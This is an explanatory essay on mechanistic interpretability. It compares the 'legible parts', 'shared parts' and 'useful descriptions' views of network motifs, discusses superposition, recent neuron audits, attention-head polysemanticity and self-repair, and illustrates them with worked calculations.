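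Artificial networks differ from most gene networks in that researchers can read off the signs and strengths of the connections and know how each neuron combines its inputs. This information narrows the possible functions considerably. Take a feedforward loop in which

Y = max(0, X − 1), Z = max(0, d·X + 2Y).

If the direct weight d is 1, Z responds to any positive X, and its response becomes steeper once X exceeds 1. If d is −1, Z stays at zero until X exceeds 2. The two circuits have the same wiring, but the first amplifies strong inputs and the second filters out weak ones. A researcher who knows the weights can tell them apart without running an experiment.

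The arithmetic of a neuron can also rule out a function. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature receiving separate inputs from two numbers cannot detect every pair that adds up to 5. If p(a, b) is the feature's input before its threshold, then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4),

because each number contributes the same amount on both sides. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. The model needs an intermediate step, and the researchers found one in features that respond to particular combinations of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

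The weights in an attribution graph are less certain than those in the original network because they come from the replacement model and apply to only one prompt. For pairs of features in their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues compared the first feature's influence on the second with how much the second changed when the first was ablated, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse after many layers.

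Weights that apply to all prompts can also be misleading. Because millions of features share the residual stream, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games had no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This made many more connections interpretable, but it handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

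## Three views of what motifs are

Researchers disagree about how much features interfere with one another inside a network, and this affects what they take a motif to be. Some think individual neurons are already legible and motifs are patterns in how those neurons connect (here called the "legible parts" view). Others think motifs are real but share neurons, so researchers must separate the features before they can read the motifs (the "shared parts" view). A third group sees a motif as one useful description of a network among several (the "useful descriptions" view).

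### Legible parts

*Zoom In* made three claims in 2020, which it called speculative: features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in activation space, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. If all three are true, a researcher who can interpret a network's features and weights can also interpret its motifs, and should find them in other networks.

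Olah and colleagues wanted such readings to be falsifiable. They observed that researchers often judged an interpretability method by its usefulness rather than by whether its results were true, perhaps because it is so hard to make true statements about a whole network. A circuit is small enough that researchers can make definite claims about it and others can check them.

The 2020 essay considered the idea that any neuron might yield an understandable concept under serious investigation, but rejected it because of polysemantic neurons. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, now defends something close to that idea. He set out his case, which he describes as a working hypothesis, in an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026.

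In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contrasts two principles by which a network might assign features to neurons. Under generalisation, features share a neuron because they are related. Under superposition, a network that has run out of neurons puts unrelated features on the same neuron because they rarely interfere. A network could group unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from finding two of them on the same neuron.

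Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to a motif he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained neuron could mistake its inputs for an arbitrary mixture. He also rejects the car and dog circuit that *Zoom In* used to illustrate superposition, one of the motifs on its original list, because he finds that no later neuron uses the supposed combination.

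His argument has four steps, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes from the essay:

1. Networks use one learning principle, at least nearly everywhere, so nothing prevents researchers from studying neurons directly.
2. With modern models and tools, this research goes much better than most people expect.
3. Understanding compounds, so the work gets easier as researchers explain more of the network. At a minimum, a network's own mechanisms should therefore be part of the toolkit.
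4. This might be most of what researchers need, and interpretability might be far more tractable than they have assumed, possibly soon. Cammarata marks this step as "highly speculative".

The first three steps support only the third step's modest conclusion. Even if researchers could describe every neuron, they would still have to explain how thousands of them produce a behaviour together.

The third step also departs from the 2020 strategy of studying circuits small enough for definite claims. Cammarata suggests that a whole network may be easier to understand than the part a researcher cares about most, because every explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours. He compares this to solving a jigsaw or a crossword. But a wrong crossword answer also constrains its neighbours, so earlier explanations help with later ones only if they are mostly right.

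Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others have since made the claim about neurons more precise. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), they characterise a neuron by its role in circuits, meaning which earlier parts of the network drive it and how later parts use its output. They treat whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings as secondary. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions that a short description can cover, not that every neuron means one thing. Cammarata calls monosemanticity (having a single meaning) "almost the wrong question" in a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

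A neuron's effect on the output can also connect inputs that seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron that promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They accept that networks usually spread a fact over many neurons, but argue that the fact remains readable because those neurons generally represent related concepts. A motif could therefore have readable parts without being easy to remove.

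### Shared parts

The case for shared parts starts from the point that a network would benefit from representing many more features than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this in its account of the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, noting that even recognising dogs takes many subsidiary features. Most features are absent from most inputs, so two features can overlap and seldom interfere. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and gives no separate reward for keeping features apart, so it favours overlap whenever the extra features reduce the error by more than the interference increases it.

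Two neurons that carry five features show the trade-off. Suppose the neurons can take negative values, and let the features have directions d₁ to d₅, each of length 1 and 72 degrees from the next, like the corners of a regular pentagon. If h is the vector of the two activations, a later part of the network can estimate feature i with the dot product

rᵢ = dᵢ · h.

When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five estimates are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and a threshold of 0.5 picks out the correct feature. When features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the estimates are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The same threshold picks out feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. If features 1 and 3 almost never occur together, this error does little harm, and the two neurons can represent five features instead of the two they could represent without overlap.

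If this happens throughout a network, a union of two features may still exist, but every neuron that implements it is also used for something else. Researchers therefore have to decompose the activations into features first, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then look for motifs among those features. This is compatible with the 2020 claims, under which features could already be directions instead of single neurons.

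Some researchers came to see the decomposition as a practical problem. *What are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Olah was "very optimistic" about superposition and called it primarily an engineering problem. It also notes that Ryan Greenblatt and others were more sceptical about how useful sparse autoencoders would be.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that features overlap, although researchers often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features may have a perfectly good set of separate directions that simply don't line up with the neurons. For example, suppose two features have activations a and b, and two neurons have activations

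n₁ = a + b, n₂ = a − b.

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the feature directions are at right angles, so a researcher can recover the activations exactly as a = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and b = (n₁ − n₂)/2. The network has enough dimensions for both features, and they don't interfere, but its neurons are still the wrong units. Superposition could therefore be rare, as Cammarata claims, and researchers still might not be able to read neurons directly.

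Getting readable motifs from a decomposition requires the further assumption that the parts are interpretable. If features are directions and each one stands for an interpretable concept, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether each feature does stand for such a concept. A network could represent all its basic variables as overlapping directions, and many of those variables might still not match any concept people can interpret. A perfect decomposition would then give researchers the right parts, but not necessarily motifs they could understand.

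### Useful descriptions

The first two views assume that a network contains particular motifs and that the difficulty lies in finding them. The third view starts from how researchers establish an explanation. They choose a behaviour, a score and a set of units, then accept an explanation if it passes certain tests. If several incompatible explanations pass, researchers cannot tell from the tests which motif the network "really" contains.

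In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in terms of identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely, given certain assumptions. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into an algorithm (the "what") and its location in the network (the "where"). Some researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place where the network implements it. Either procedure could fail to identify a unique algorithm, a unique location or both.

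The function XOR shows what is at stake for motifs. Two ways to compute it are

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B).

The first algorithm ends in an intersection and the second in a union. They give the same output for every input, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues found that, in one very small network, both algorithms also perfectly passed a test that intervenes on the intermediate steps, which researchers would expect to tell them apart. By that criterion, the network can be said to contain either motif.

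Explanations that serve different purposes can differ and still be correct. For example, an account of a network's algorithm and an account of its individual weights can both be correct because they simplify the network in different ways. Méloux and colleagues found explanations that contradicted one another even when they held the purpose and the method of simplification fixed.

Researchers' purposes and methods also vary, and these choices can change which motifs appear, even before identifiability becomes a question. For example, the importance of induction heads depends on the score used to measure it, and the paths in an attribution graph depend on the type of transcoder.

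One response is to judge explanations by how well they predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic stance and apply it to a dispute about interventions that may activate dormant pathways. Critics said these interventions could misrepresent the network's real mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. Both can be right, because the critics wanted the actual mechanism and the defenders wanted a useful model.

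A pragmatic researcher can also work with an incomplete description. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, worries that even if people can understand some of what a neuron does, a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. A partial description may be enough to predict one behaviour, but not to rule out that the same neuron contributes to a dangerous one.

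Méloux and colleagues treat the pragmatic stance as optional. For those who want a unique explanation, they discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring the explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They also say uniqueness may be unattainable, as it may be in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions.

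Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more realist position. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing "ontic" explanations, which concern what is actually in the network. This conflicts with treating motifs as merely convenient descriptions, but a network could still contain more than one explanation that fits equally well.

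### Concessions and predictions

These positions partly overlap. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what a researcher counts as a single concept. Nanda's objection to Cammarata concerns the same choice. Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The claim that neurons are legible also covers only part of a transformer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers MLP layers fairly tractable already but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

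Those who favour decomposition can accept that some neurons are interpretable, including InceptionV1's curve detectors. They also have to account for conflicting results from their own methods. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results, after which researchers gave up hope of "One True Technique".

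On the pragmatic view, some descriptions are still better than others, since one that fails to predict the effects of interventions is of little use. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from toy networks and may not apply to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Changing a network's size should help to distinguish legible from shared parts. Cammarata expects neurons in a smaller network to represent broader concepts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, for example. If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, a smaller network should instead mix more unrelated features in the same neurons. These researchers' arguments imply the following answers for the three tests of a clean motif, though none of them frames predictions in those terms.

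| Question | Legible parts | Shared parts | Useful descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each part single-purpose? | Mostly, if related uses count as one job | Neurons often are not, but features can be after decomposition | It depends on what the analyst counts as one job |
| Is the motif separable? | Sometimes, but a legible motif may be spread over many neurons | Not by removing neurons, but perhaps by removing features | It depends on which behaviours the analyst checks |
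| Is the motif reproducible? | Yes, with adequate tools | The features should recur, but different neurons may carry them | Different methods may give different motifs, even in one network |
| Can training produce clean motifs? | Ordinary training largely does, given a suitable architecture | Yes, if it rewards separation or the network has enough room, probably at some cost | It may reduce the number of valid descriptions without leaving only one |

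## Does each part do one job?

The legible-parts and shared-parts views differ most sharply over individual neurons. When a neuron responds to several things, researchers may have described a single job badly, or the network may have put unrelated features on the same neuron to save space. How many jobs a neuron has also depends on whether researchers identify a job by the inputs that activate the neuron, by what its output changes, or by its role in a circuit.

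### The case for sharing

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimised the squared error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the true features and controlled how often each one was active. They could then read from W which features the network had kept.

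One network had to represent five features in only two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon, as in the earlier two-neuron example. In this arrangement, a feature active at strength 1 adds a false signal of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to each of its two neighbours, and the ReLU removes the negative signals to the other two features.

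A simplified calculation shows when this arrangement helps. Suppose all features are equally important, each is either absent or active at strength 1, and there are no bias terms. The table gives the squared error, averaged over the possible combinations of active features.

| Number of active features | Two features kept, three dropped | All five kept, 72° apart |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.60 | 0.19 |
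| Two | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| All five | 3.00 | 5.00 |

When all five features are active, their directions cancel out and the network recovers nothing. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one feature is active on about 48 inputs in 1,000, and two or more are active on only about one. The network then gains far more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

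A negative bias can remove all the interference from a feature that is active alone. If each direction has a length of about 1.2 and each bias is −0.45, a single feature at strength 1 gives an output of 1 for itself and 0 for its neighbours. But the bias also makes the output too low for weak features. A feature at strength 0.5 gives about 0.28, and one below 0.31 gives 0.

The nonlinearity is essential for superposition. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, and it always kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, superposition began with pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. When one is active, the other receives a negative signal, which the ReLU sets to zero. The two features can therefore share one dimension without error unless they occur together.

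### Limits of the toy model

The experiment showed that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They chose the number of dimensions and the rarity of the features, whereas nobody knows how many features a language model would benefit from representing or how many its neurons can hold. The toy features also occurred independently, while related features in real networks, such as a city and the state it belongs to, often occur together.

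The pentagon also reveals little about individual neurons, because rotating it changes which features each of the two hidden units responds to without changing the network's output. If R is a rotation, replacing the weights W with RW has no effect on the output, since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues normally reserve the word "neuron" for units that the architecture makes special, for example by applying a ReLU. They also found that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition, so features can share units in computation as well as storage.

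"Toy Models of Superposition" lists four properties that a representation might have, each stricter than the last. It can divide into features, the features can correspond to directions, those directions can avoid overlapping, and they can line up with individual neurons. A polysemantic neuron is evidence only that the fourth property fails. Superposition, which is a failure of the third, can occur even in a word's starting vector, which has no neurons in this sense. So counting polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition, and showing that most neurons have one job would not rule it out in the residual stream.

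### Neuron 4e:55

The best-known example of a neuron with unrelated jobs is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which *Zoom In* described in 2020 as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, a co-author of that essay, argued that it detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both taper to a point. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

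The new reading explains responses that would be unexpected if the neuron merely combined cats with cars. According to HeadTopics, pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, whereas round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times reports that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they have in common. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes. If a plain drawing of a V activated the neuron as strongly as a photograph of a cat, the shape would explain the whole response. If the photograph activated it three times as strongly, the shape might explain why cats and cars share the neuron, but the neuron would also carry information about cats or cars. Similar drawings helped establish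 what InceptionV1's curve detectors do. Cat legs, which were on the 2020 list, are less obviously V-shaped than the other examples.

Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If so, many neurons that seem to mix categories could have a single geometric job. Other neurons are harder to describe this way, such as the "double curve" neuron that Gorton split mainly into two ordinary curve features.

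Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports that after architectural improvements, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the layer's neurons were easily interpretable. This suggests that a shortage of neurons had not forced unrelated features together, since the number of neurons stayed the same. However, he attributes the original problem to architectural faults that made the later layers "overflow", which could mean that those layers were short of room. The result also comes from a newly trained network, so it does not show that the original neurons had one job each.

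### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron's response extends from one pattern to another related to it, and then to another. In his example, the "iy" neuron extends to "diy", which shares letters with "iy", and then to "do it yourself", which shares its meaning with "diy". The first and last patterns have little in common, although each step follows from the one before.

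In another of his examples, a neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on some web addresses in Base64 (an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits). At first he thought the mixture was arbitrary. But when he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr", according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. A researcher who looked only at the raw text would have counted three unrelated meanings.

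This explanation makes jobs hard to count. If a chain of related steps is enough to make two meanings one job, the standard can be very loose, because short chains connect many unrelated things. For example, changing one letter at a time turns "cat" into "dog" through "cot" and "cog". If every pair of meanings must be directly related, "iy" and "do it yourself" count as two jobs. Cammarata proposes treating a neuron that means two or three things as one neuron with grouped meanings, because the network has placed them together as similar.

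Recursive generalization is more than a new label because it predicts the order in which a neuron starts responding to different inputs. In copies of a model saved during training, the neuron should respond to "iy" before "diy", and to "diy" before "do it yourself". Superposition gives no reason to expect intermediate steps or a particular order. Researchers could therefore test recursive generalization on neurons whose final meanings look unrelated, including neurons not selected for fitting the explanation.

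Cammarata lists several other reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic: poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning by the network, and superposition itself. He says calling a neuron polysemantic often means that the observer hasn't found a good explanation yet. That was apparently true of 4e:55. But on this view, a neuron that really does several jobs could be considered "not yet explained" indefinitely, unless researchers decide in advance how long to search and what would count as failure.

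### The 2026 audits

The broadest evidence for single-purpose neurons comes from Cammarata's preliminary audits of language models. The main audit covers Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. It counts poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity) instead of neurons.

The neurons in many recent language models have two poles because they multiply two numbers. With an input vector x, a neuron of this type, called SwiGLU, has the activation

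a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The vector g determines the "gate" value and u the "up" value. SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive. If the gate's input is 2, an up value of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, and an up value of −3 gives about −5.3. The neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second, so positive and negative activations can serve different purposes.

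In the audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. HeadTopics notes that the percentages depend on thresholds. For example, if 15% of a pole's strong activations come from a second meaning, the pole would have one main job under a 20% cut-off but two under a 10% cut-off.

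The published breakdown has no category for poles with two unrelated jobs. Such a pole would have to be counted as not yet understood, or as having one main job if the other was small. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the single-job figure higher. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles are single-purpose in 81% of neurons, and even those neurons may do a different job at each pole.

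A second figure comes from GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. In 2023, he worked on a project at OpenAI that classed only 1.7% of the same model's neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used a different test. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations. A neuron with one meaning could get a low score if GPT-4 described it badly, or if a correct description didn't say how strongly the neuron would respond to different examples.

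| | 2023 project | 2026 sample | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Question | Does a written explanation predict the activations? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? | Does the pole have one main job? |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Because of these differences, Mowshowitz warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same measure. Even the two GPT-2 XL figures measure different things, but the model is the same, so the change didn't come from better networks. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. That leaves some mixture of better tools and a more permissive standard. Researchers could separate the two by running the 2023 prediction test on the 2026 descriptions.

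### Objections to the standard

Nanda, who objects to Cammarata's loose definition of a single-meaning neuron, considers several of the essay's examples polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. The examples give some grounds for concern. One neuron responds to the feeling of vindication when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. If one concept can be this specific and another can cover every V-shaped object, an inventive observer can probably find a single description for many mixed sets of inputs.

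Other methods produce different counts because they divide meanings more finely. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break descriptions of a neuron's activations into simple conditions, then groups similar conditions into clusters. One neuron had separate clusters for causes and for uses of prepositions. Without its refinement step, the system averaged about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't refute the 2026 audits, since a method that looks for clusters will tend to find them, and five clusters might all belong to one broader job. But two reasonable methods could still give counts of one and five meanings per neuron.

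A description based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly may also miss what its weaker activations do. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 0.1% of tokens and 0.5 on another 20%. An explanation of only the strong activations could cover about a tenth of what the neuron does if importance is proportional to the size of an activation, or about two thirds if it is proportional to the square of the size.

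Tigges and colleagues address this in the technical companion to the essay by testing which activations the model needs. They remove activations below a certain strength and check how well the model still works, to find the range that an explanation has to cover. Some small activations are useful. The researchers restore "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and the up value are both negative, to recover the model's reasoning. For example, a gate input of −2 and an up value of −3 give an activation of about 0.7. This is positive, like the 5.3 in the earlier example, but it comes from inputs with the opposite signs, so the same description may not fit both.

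The companion paper also changes how researchers identify a neuron's job, by tracing the small circuits through which the neuron operates on different inputs and grouping similar circuits into "modes". A neuron can then have one mode, mostly one, or several. As an important control, the paper compares neurons with random directions in the same space. If random directions had equally simple descriptions, the result would reflect how flexible the descriptions are rather than anything special about neurons. The paper also tests whether someone can use the descriptions to detect when a neuron fires, simulate its activations and write new text that activates it. These tests are closer to the 2023 standard than a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning.

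The paper gives the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare "tornado" mode. Calling it a Colorado neuron would be right most of the time but wrong in the rare mode. That label may be good enough for someone who wants to know roughly what a network does, but Nanda's worry about incomplete explanations concerns people who need a guarantee. The Hindustan Times illustrates this worry with a neuron for pointed objects that could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even a good description of each neuron would not reveal what the two do together.

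### Jobs defined by output

Shone and Dunlap examine what neurons contribute to a model's output rather than what activates them. An MLP neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector. If it fires with the same sign on two unrelated kinds of text, its changes to the residual stream differ only in size. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for a password cracker and for the author of a Gospel, so it is polysemantic by its inputs but not by its output. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

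They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is direct evidence against this form of sharing. A neuron may still have different effects on different occasions. Later layers may respond differently to the neuron's output vector depending on what else is in the residual stream, and a two-pole neuron can add the vector in some contexts and subtract it in others.

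The 1% figure counts single occasions on which an output carries two unrelated concepts, while the 90% figure counts poles whose activity over many texts has one main explanation. A neuron could therefore never carry two unrelated concepts at once and still lack one main explanation across many texts.

### Circuits built from neurons

If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, a circuit made of neurons should be much larger than a circuit made of cleaner features, because each feature would require many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this by tracing circuits directly through MLP neurons. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. A simple version of such an estimate for neuron i is

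cᵢ = aᵢ × ∂m/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and m is a score such as the difference between two logits. This approximates how much m would fall if the researcher set the activation to zero. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, its estimated contribution is 0.8. Researchers can then rank the neurons and check how many of them a circuit needs to reproduce or control the behaviour.

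Arora and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs" (sparse autoencoders). On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They also studied how the model names the capital of the state containing a given city, a task Lindsey and colleagues had analysed with transcoder features. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

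This weakens the practical case for decomposing a network before looking for its circuits, since researchers can avoid training a second network that only approximates the first. It is weaker evidence about whether neurons are single-purpose, because a circuit for one task can be small even if its neurons also take part in many others. Suppose a model performs 1,000 tasks, each with a circuit of 100 neurons. The circuits could use 100,000 neurons with no overlap, or they could all draw on the same 5,000, with each neuron taking part in 20 tasks on average. Circuit size is the same in both cases, so to distinguish them researchers would have to compare circuits across tasks and check whether a neuron that recurs does the same thing each time.

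The result also depends on which autoencoders the neurons are compared with. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activation unexplained, and a poor one could need many features to trace a behaviour that a better one would explain with a few. Neurons could therefore do as well as current autoencoders even if better units exist.

### Attention heads

Attention heads are larger units than neurons and more likely to have several jobs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 36,864 MLP neurons. Each neuron writes along a single direction, while each head can write to a space of up to 64 dimensions. A head can therefore write unrelated kinds of information in separate directions on different occasions, even if the network has spare capacity.

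*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that both neurons and attention heads seem polysemantic by default. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues made the most systematic estimate for heads in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on attention layer outputs, used the resulting features to study the role of every head in GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles.

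That figure is for a different kind of unit from the 90% of Qwen3-32B poles with one main job, so both results can be correct. It also relies on human judgements about which roles are unrelated, and the autoencoder may have split one broad role into several features. But heads and neurons differ roughly as one would expect from their sizes, and this difference limits how far the neuron audits support the view that a whole transformer has legible parts.

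Closer study can also show that heads with the same label have different, more specific jobs, just as one head may have several. Kissane and colleagues asked why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. They found evidence that some specialise in matching a long repeated passage before they copy the next token, while others respond to a short match.

A head's role can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads through training, along with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

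Whether such a head passes the single-purpose test depends on when in training the researcher applies it. The head may be an induction head early in training, a function-vector head later, and do some of both in between. In the final model, some heads score highly on both measures. This overlap could be left over from the transition, or it could be a lasting combination that the model uses. To tell which, a researcher would need to check whether the overlap keeps shrinking with more training and whether removing only the induction part of the head's output hurts the model's performance.

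### What would settle the question

The two explanations of shared neurons differ on which features should share a neuron. If superposition is the cause, they should be features that rarely appear in the same input, whether or not they are related. If recursive generalization is the cause, they should resemble one another. Researchers could test this with 200 neurons that each have at least two distinct groups of inputs. For each neuron, a judge would see a description of one group and choose its partner from two candidates, one from the same neuron and one from another neuron in the same layer. If features share neurons arbitrarily, the judge should choose correctly about 100 times, and would seldom get more than 114 right by chance. If related features share neurons, the score should be much higher.

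The judge must not know which neuron each group came from, because people who know that two meanings come from the same neuron tend to find a connection. The test would also need a random sample that includes neurons that are hard to describe. Pairs like "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated even if recursive generalization had produced them, so researchers would need to examine those neurons in earlier copies of the model.

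A high score would help explain why meanings share neurons, but not whether the descriptions are complete. To test completeness, researchers could describe a neuron using one set of texts, then use that description to predict its activations on another set. The test would include weak activations and give more weight to activations that affect the model's output. Researchers would need to set the passing score beforehand and apply the same procedure to random directions and sparse autoencoder features. Neurons would be the better units if their descriptions predicted more of the model's behaviour than equally long descriptions of the alternatives. Attention heads would need a separate test in which each description also covers what the head writes, because where a head attends does not determine what it writes.

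## Can a motif be removed without disturbing the rest?

Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles, so removing a motif built from heads should disturb other functions. Removal can also do less damage than expected, because other parts of the network may make up for the loss. A motif is not cleanly separable if either effect is large.

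### Direct and total effects

Researchers detect repair by comparing two measurements. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token, with the rest of the network held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher ablates the head and lets later parts of the network respond. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Changes in later parts have restored the other 1.4, or 70% of the direct effect.

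Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, this is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4.

The formula gives the amount repaired minus any loss that removing the head causes in later parts of the network. Suppose the same head also supplies information to later heads, which add 1 less to the logit without it. With no repair, the logit would fall by 3. If it falls by only 0.6, the network has restored 2.4, but the formula still gives 1.4. If the loss exceeds the head's direct effect, the formula gives a negative number. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later parts perform worse without the head.

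Simple redundancy is different from self-repair. If several heads do the same job, the model may still answer correctly after one is removed, but the logit falls by that head's full direct effect because no other part has compensated. A researcher who measures only accuracy could mistake this redundancy for self-repair.

### Backup heads

In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, removing the regular name mover heads doesn't remove their function. When researchers ablate them, the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found take over copying the name "Mary".

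Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names on more varied text with nothing ablated, so they are not just spares for when other heads fail. In another test, they took the residual stream that the regular name movers read and fed it to the backup heads, which sit in later layers. The backup heads then began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal in the residual stream, and that the regular name movers usually cancel it once they have copied the name. If those heads are missing, the signal remains and the next capable heads respond to it, without any part of the network needing to detect the damage.

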